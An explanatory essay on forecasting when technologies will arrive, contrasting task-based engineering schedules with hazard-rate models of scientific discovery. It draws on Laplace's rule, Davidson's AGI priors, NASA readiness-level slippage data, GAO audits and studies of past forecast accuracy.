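A forecaster can estimate the chance that a discovery will come by a given year, even though nobody can schedule it. This estimate requires different mathematics from an engineering schedule, and a forecaster who treats a missing discovery as one more task will be much too confident about the date.

### Adding up tasks

Suppose an engineering project consists of 25 tasks that must follow one another. Each takes four months on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical error) of two months. The expected total is 100 months, about as long as Apollo took. If the errors are independent, some tasks finish early and others late, so the errors partly cancel. For n tasks with mean length μ and standard deviation σ, the typical error in the total, as a share of the total, is

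(σ / μ) / √n

Suppose a project consists of 25 similar tasks done in sequence and is expected to take 100 months. If the standard deviation for a single task is 50% of its expected time, and the tasks' durations are independent, the standard deviation for the whole project is only 10%, or ten months. A planner who doesn't know much about each task can still give the project a 90% chance of finishing within 113 months.

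In practice the errors are not independent. A budget cut or an accident such as the Apollo 1 fire delays many tasks at once. If the correlation between the errors of any two tasks is ρ, the typical error becomes

(σ / μ) × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With ρ at 0.2, this is 24% for 25 tasks, and it never falls below 22% however many tasks there are. Shared causes also tend to make projects late rather than early, because a four-month task can finish at most four months early but can run over by years.

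Parallel work causes a further delay. Suppose a project needs five teams to each complete a separate chain of 25 tasks, and each team has an even chance of finishing within 100 months. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five finish by then is one in 32. The project doesn't reach an even chance of finishing until month 111, even though every team gave an honest estimate. Planners call this merge bias. Dubos and Saleh apply similar reasoning to spacecraft, treating each one as a portfolio of instruments whose number and uneven maturity affect the delivery date.

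Shared causes and parallel chains could easily produce a slip ratio like Apollo's 1.24 against its internal target, but could hardly produce a ratio of 4.

### Waiting for discoveries

The simplest model of a discovery gives it a constant hazard rate h, meaning the chance per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. The chance that it happens within t years is then

1 − e^(−ht)

and the average wait is 1/h. If the average wait is ten years, the chance within ten years is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The chance reaches one half in about year 7 but does not reach 90% until year 23.

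In this model, after ten years of waiting for the discovery, the average remaining wait is still ten years. Engineers who have finished half of their tasks, by contrast, have only about half the work left. But a discovery can also come surprisingly early. If it has an even chance of arriving within a given period, it has a 29% chance of arriving in the first half of that period. The 25-task project with independent errors has practically no chance of finishing in half its expected time.

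Many goals need several discoveries, and researchers may not be able to start on the second until they have made the first. The table assumes an average wait of ten years for each.

| Discoveries needed in sequence | Average wait | Chance within ten years | Even chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 63% | Year 7 | Year 23 |
| 2 | 20 years | 26% | Year 17 | Year 39 |
| 3 | 30 years | 8% | Year 27 | Year 53 |

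A forecaster who has noticed only the first of three missing discoveries will say 63% when the true chance is 8%. This mistake is easy to make because the later problems may become visible only after someone solves the first. Papert's plan for the Summer Vision Project, for example, listed unsolved problems alongside ordinary programming tasks.

A more careful forecaster allows for steps that nobody has noticed. Someone might think it 50% likely that one discovery is missing, 25% likely that two are, and 25% likely that three are. The chance within ten years is then

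0.50 × 63% + 0.25 × 26% + 0.25 × 8% ≈ 40%

Under the same model, the ranges given by RAND's 1964 panels were too narrow. For a single discovery with a constant hazard rate, the 90% date should be 3.3 times as far away as the even-chance date, not 1.8 times. The science panel's 90% date for fusion power should then have been about 2037, not 2004.

Having several routes to a goal makes reaching it soon much more likely. If any one of three discoveries would be enough and different teams look for all three at once, the hazard rates add up, and the chance of making at least one of the discoveries within ten years rises from 63% to 95%.

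### When the hazard rate changes

A hazard rate can rise when more people join a field or when better tools let each of them test more ideas. A discovery with a constant rate of 2% a year has an even chance of arriving within 35 years and a 90% chance within 115. If the rate starts at 2% and doubles every five years, those waits shrink to 13 and 20 years.

Forecasters who assume a constant rate of discovery can therefore predict a discovery much too late. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was 29 years, but AI did it within two. At a constant rate that matched the median, the chance of that was only about 5%. It could have been luck, but many other recent AI forecasts were also too slow, so it is more likely that the rate was higher than the researchers thought or rose after they answered.

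The rate of discovery can also fall. Sponsors can stop funding a field, as American agencies did with machine translation after 1966. Researchers may make the easiest discoveries first. Doubling the number of researchers also usually produces less than twice as many new ideas, because some researchers duplicate others' work. A forecaster who expects the rate to rise should name what is growing, such as the number of researchers or the speed of experiments, and explain why it would help with the particular problem.

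### A record with no success in it

The hardest part is choosing a hazard rate for something that has never happened. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simple rule in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace assumed that before the first trial, every possible success rate was equally likely. After n trials with no success, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

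m / (n + m + 1)

Researchers have been trying to build intelligent machines since the Dartmouth summer study of 1956. If each year counts as one trial, they have had 70 trials without producing human-level AI. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1/72 chance (1.4%) that they will succeed in the next year and a 10/81 chance (12%) that they will succeed within the next ten.

The rule is unreliable when the record is short. In 1960, after only four years of failure, it would have given Simon's twenty-year prediction an 80% chance of being right.

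The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. If the effort put into AI doubles every ten years, researchers will put in about as much effort over the next ten years as over the previous 70. Counting units of effort instead of years raises the ten-year chance from 12% to about 50%.

Laplace's rule also leaves out everything about a year except whether it brought success. It therefore counts 2026, when AI settled several famous mathematical problems, as a failure just like 1957. The rule gives a perpetual motion machine some chance of working next year, although the laws of physics make one impossible.

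Davidson adapted this approach to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that his model is a series of trials that each succeed or fail, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias.

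Davidson's main change was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial, where Laplace's assumption fixes it at one half. In the simplest version, if the first-year chance is 1/k, the chance of success in the next m years after n failures is

m / (k − 1 + n + m)

Setting k to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Raising k to 300 lowers the chance that Simon's 1960 prediction would come true from 80% to 6%. With the same k, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 would have been 16/379, or about 4%, at the end of 2020, after 64 years of failure.

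Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible assumptions gave anything from 1% to 18%. He also tried counting trials in researcher-years and in computation, both of which had been growing quickly. Other versions allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible or requires several achievements together.

One objection is that AI research has no clear first trial, so estimating its chance of success is largely a matter of judgement. The trials also differ greatly. If nobody could have built AGI on a 1960s computer, that decade's failures are weak evidence about the chances on today's machines. And the method deliberately leaves out direct evidence of how capable AI has become. It is therefore best used as a starting point. In 1960, when there was little direct evidence, it would have been a useful check on Simon's confidence. By 2026 there was a great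 deal, and a forecaster had good reason to give a probability well above 8%.

### How late immature technology runs

Forecasters of engineering projects can use records of completed ones. In the 1980s NASA introduced technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale of how far engineers have tested a technology. At level 1 someone has observed the basic principles, and at level 9 the finished system has worked on a real mission. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) compared the levels at which 28 NASA programmes started with how late they finished.

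| Level at the start | What had already worked | Average delay | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Components in a laboratory | 78% | 1.78 |
| 5 | Components in realistic conditions | 57% | 1.57 |
| 6 | A prototype in realistic conditions | 20% | 1.20 |
| 7 | A prototype in space | 19% | 1.19 |
| 8 | The complete system, in qualification tests | 7% | 1.07 |

The range of delays also narrowed as readiness rose, although at every level at least one programme finished almost on time. To turn these figures into margins, Dubos and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the averages and assumed that delays follow a bell curve. They calculated that a programme starting at level 6 with a margin of 30% has a 50% chance of being late. A margin of 43% reduces that chance to 20%, and a margin of 56% reduces it to 5%. Webb suggested a margin of about 30% for Apollo, which may help explain why NASA came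 so close to missing the deadline.

These figures are rough because there were only about six programmes at each level. To get one level for a whole spacecraft, the researchers averaged its components' levels, weighted by cost, and rounded down. Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, re-examined some of the claims about risk and probability in a later paper by the group. Many of the other studies use the same few American government programmes, as Bakke and Haskins (2018) point out, so they provide less independent support than their number suggests. A level records what engineers have already tested, which may not indicate how hard the next step will be.

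The data include no programme that started below level 4, so they do not cover research-limited goals. Extending the fitted curve to level 2, where only a concept exists, gives a slip ratio of 3.7. This is close to the ratio for Simon's chess prediction, but the match may be a coincidence because there are no data at that level.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has found a similar pattern in weapons programmes. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) assessed 54 of them. Those that began development with mature technology, which had already worked in its intended environment, were on average 7 months, or 9%, behind schedule. Those that began with immature technology were on average 13 months, or 13%, behind. Development costs differed much more, growing by 9% in the first group and 41% in the second.

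GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) reported cost growth of 4.8% for programmes with mature technology and 34.9% for the rest. The Defense Department preferred a looser standard, which required a technology to have worked only in a relevant environment, such as a realistic simulation. Programmes that met this standard had cost growth of 18.8%, so the last stage of testing apparently made a large difference. GAO concluded that successful developers know "invention cannot be scheduled" and keep it out of product development.

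The audits are weaker evidence about dates than about costs. Many of the programmes were unfinished, so their delays could still grow. Only 10% of those in the 2006 assessment had started with all their technologies mature, so the comparison group is very small. More ambitious programmes are also more likely to use new technology, and might have run late for other reasons.

Twenty years later the practice was still common. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies, although the route was supposed to take no more than five years. Some larger programmes had also delayed their intermediate milestones without changing the final delivery date, which made that date less believable. NASA did much the same with Apollo in early 1963.

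### Which technology forecasts come true

Studies of long-range technology forecasts give very different success rates, mostly because they define success differently. Under a common rule, a forecast succeeds if its error is at most 30% of the time allowed, which means a slip ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that, by this rule, about 38% of forecasts made up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those made further ahead.

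Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, mainly by the same rule. About 35% succeeded, including 37% of those about technology. Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those that relied on expert opinion. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 study, so this comparison may not apply to expert forecasts in general. Researchers could verify only 57% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess.

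Of the 61 RAND forecasts that Mullins checked, 11 succeeded, or 18%. The hazard-rate model suggests that this test is extremely hard to pass. Even if someone knows the hazard rate of a discovery exactly and names the year by which it has an even chance of arriving, there is only a 21% chance that it will arrive within 30% of the predicted wait. For an engineering project with a typical error of 24%, the same test gives a success rate of almost 80%. The 21% is only loosely comparable to RAND's 18%, since some of RAND's forecasts did not wait on a discovery and others gave a range of years. Still, a low score for naming dates is not enough to show that the experts judged badly, though they should have given wider ranges.

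*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher success rate. Ten senior US Army scientists judged 81 forecasts from the 1990s about what would exist by 2020, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. A forecast could count as true if a finished system had passed its tests anywhere in the world, even if no army used it, and early arrival did not count against it. The test therefore measured how well people could predict what was coming, but not when it would arrive. Fye and colleagues made the same distinction, concluding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

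In the military study, forecasts about sensing, communication and other information technologies scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles scored 0.65. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) had earlier reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967. A panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication correct, and less than half of those in other fields. Albright suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers steadily becoming cheaper and more powerful.

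Such trends are useful when a goal mainly needs cheaper or faster versions of something that already works. They helped people foresee electronic databases but not the date of good machine translation, because nobody knew how fast a computer had to be to translate well, or what program it should run.

None of these studies proves that long-range forecasters have much skill. Open Philanthropy notes that most forecasting exercises have no simple baseline, such as extending the previous trend in a straight line, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Kott and Perconti also did not count the important technologies that their forecasters failed to mention.

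### Forecasts that depend on money

If a goal still needs funding, a forecaster can make one estimate that assumes the money comes and another that assumes it does not, then combine them:

P(by the date) = P(funded) × P(by the date, if funded) + P(not funded) × P(by the date, if not funded)

A forecaster in 1964 might have given a permanent lunar base an 80% chance by 1984 if Apollo-sized budgets continued and a 5% chance if they did not. If the forecaster thought the chance of continued funding was 50%, the overall forecast would have been about 43%. When Congress began cutting NASA's budget, the forecaster could have lowered the chance of funding to 20%, and so the overall forecast to 20%, without changing their view of the rockets. After the budget fell, only the 5% forecast would have applied, and the lack of a base in 1984 would not have counted against the 80% forecast.

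The condition in a conditional forecast has to be something people can check, such as a budget of at least $5 billion a year until 1975. "With sufficient funding" is too vague, because anyone can say after a failure that the funding was insufficient. A conditional forecast also does not show how much difference the money makes. Governments tend to fund projects that experts already consider feasible, so funded projects would probably do better than the rest even if the money had little effect.

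When a goal depends on research discoveries, funding changes the hazard rate. If doubling a field's budget raises the rate from 5% to 8% a year, the chance of a discovery within ten years rises from 39% to 55%. That increase may be well worth the money, but it doesn't make the discovery predictable enough to schedule.

### Questions to ask about a date

Five questions help in judging any claim that a technology will arrive by a certain date.

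1. Has every part worked somewhere, at least in a test? If so, the forecaster can add up tasks and look at the delays of similar projects. If nobody knows how to make one of the parts, it needs a hazard rate, and there may be other missing parts that nobody has noticed.
2. Is there a test of success that an outsider could apply? Without one, people can argue about the result indefinitely or change the definition to fit.
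3. Who is committed to paying, and for how long? Approved budgets and signed contracts are better evidence than speeches.
4. Is the date a target or a forecast? Managers may choose a target that they expect to miss, as Webb's fifty-fifty estimate shows. It is worth asking them for a second date that they are 90% sure of meeting.
5. How large is the margin? For an engineering project, compare it with the 20% to 80% by which NASA programmes have typically slipped when they started at levels 4 to 7. If early milestones are slipping but the final date has not moved, the margin is shrinking.

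The table applies these questions to two old dates and two current ones.

| Question | Moon landing by the end of 1969, as seen in late 1962 | Chess champion by 1967, as seen in 1957 | American Moon landing in 2028, as seen in late 2026 | OpenAI's automated AI researcher by March 2028, as seen in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has every part worked? | No, but engineers knew what to test next | No, and nobody could program a strong player's judgement | No, refuelling between two Starships is untested | No, models did poorly at inventing a training method |
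| Is there an outside test? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, OpenAI chooses the definition |
| Who is paying? | Congress, with the highest priority | Nobody in particular | Congress, with contracts for two landers | OpenAI and its investors |
| Target or forecast? | Public deadline, with an earlier target and odds for both | Forecast without odds | Target | Target without odds |
| Margin | About two years | None | None announced | None announced |

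The planned 2028 Moon landing resembles Apollo in most respects, but NASA has announced no schedule margin for it. NASA adopted its current plan in February 2026, about 34 months before the end of 2028. A 20% delay, the average for NASA programmes that started at level 6, would move the landing to the middle of 2029. The level 5 average of 57%, which may be more realistic while refuelling is untested, would move it to the second half of 2030.

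Past delays are less useful for forecasting OpenAI's date, because the main uncertainty is how many discoveries are missing. In December 2026 the company had about 16 months left. If each missing discovery takes two years on average, the chance of success by the deadline is about 49% with one missing and 14% with two that must be made in sequence. Both figures would be higher if AI tools sped up the discoveries.
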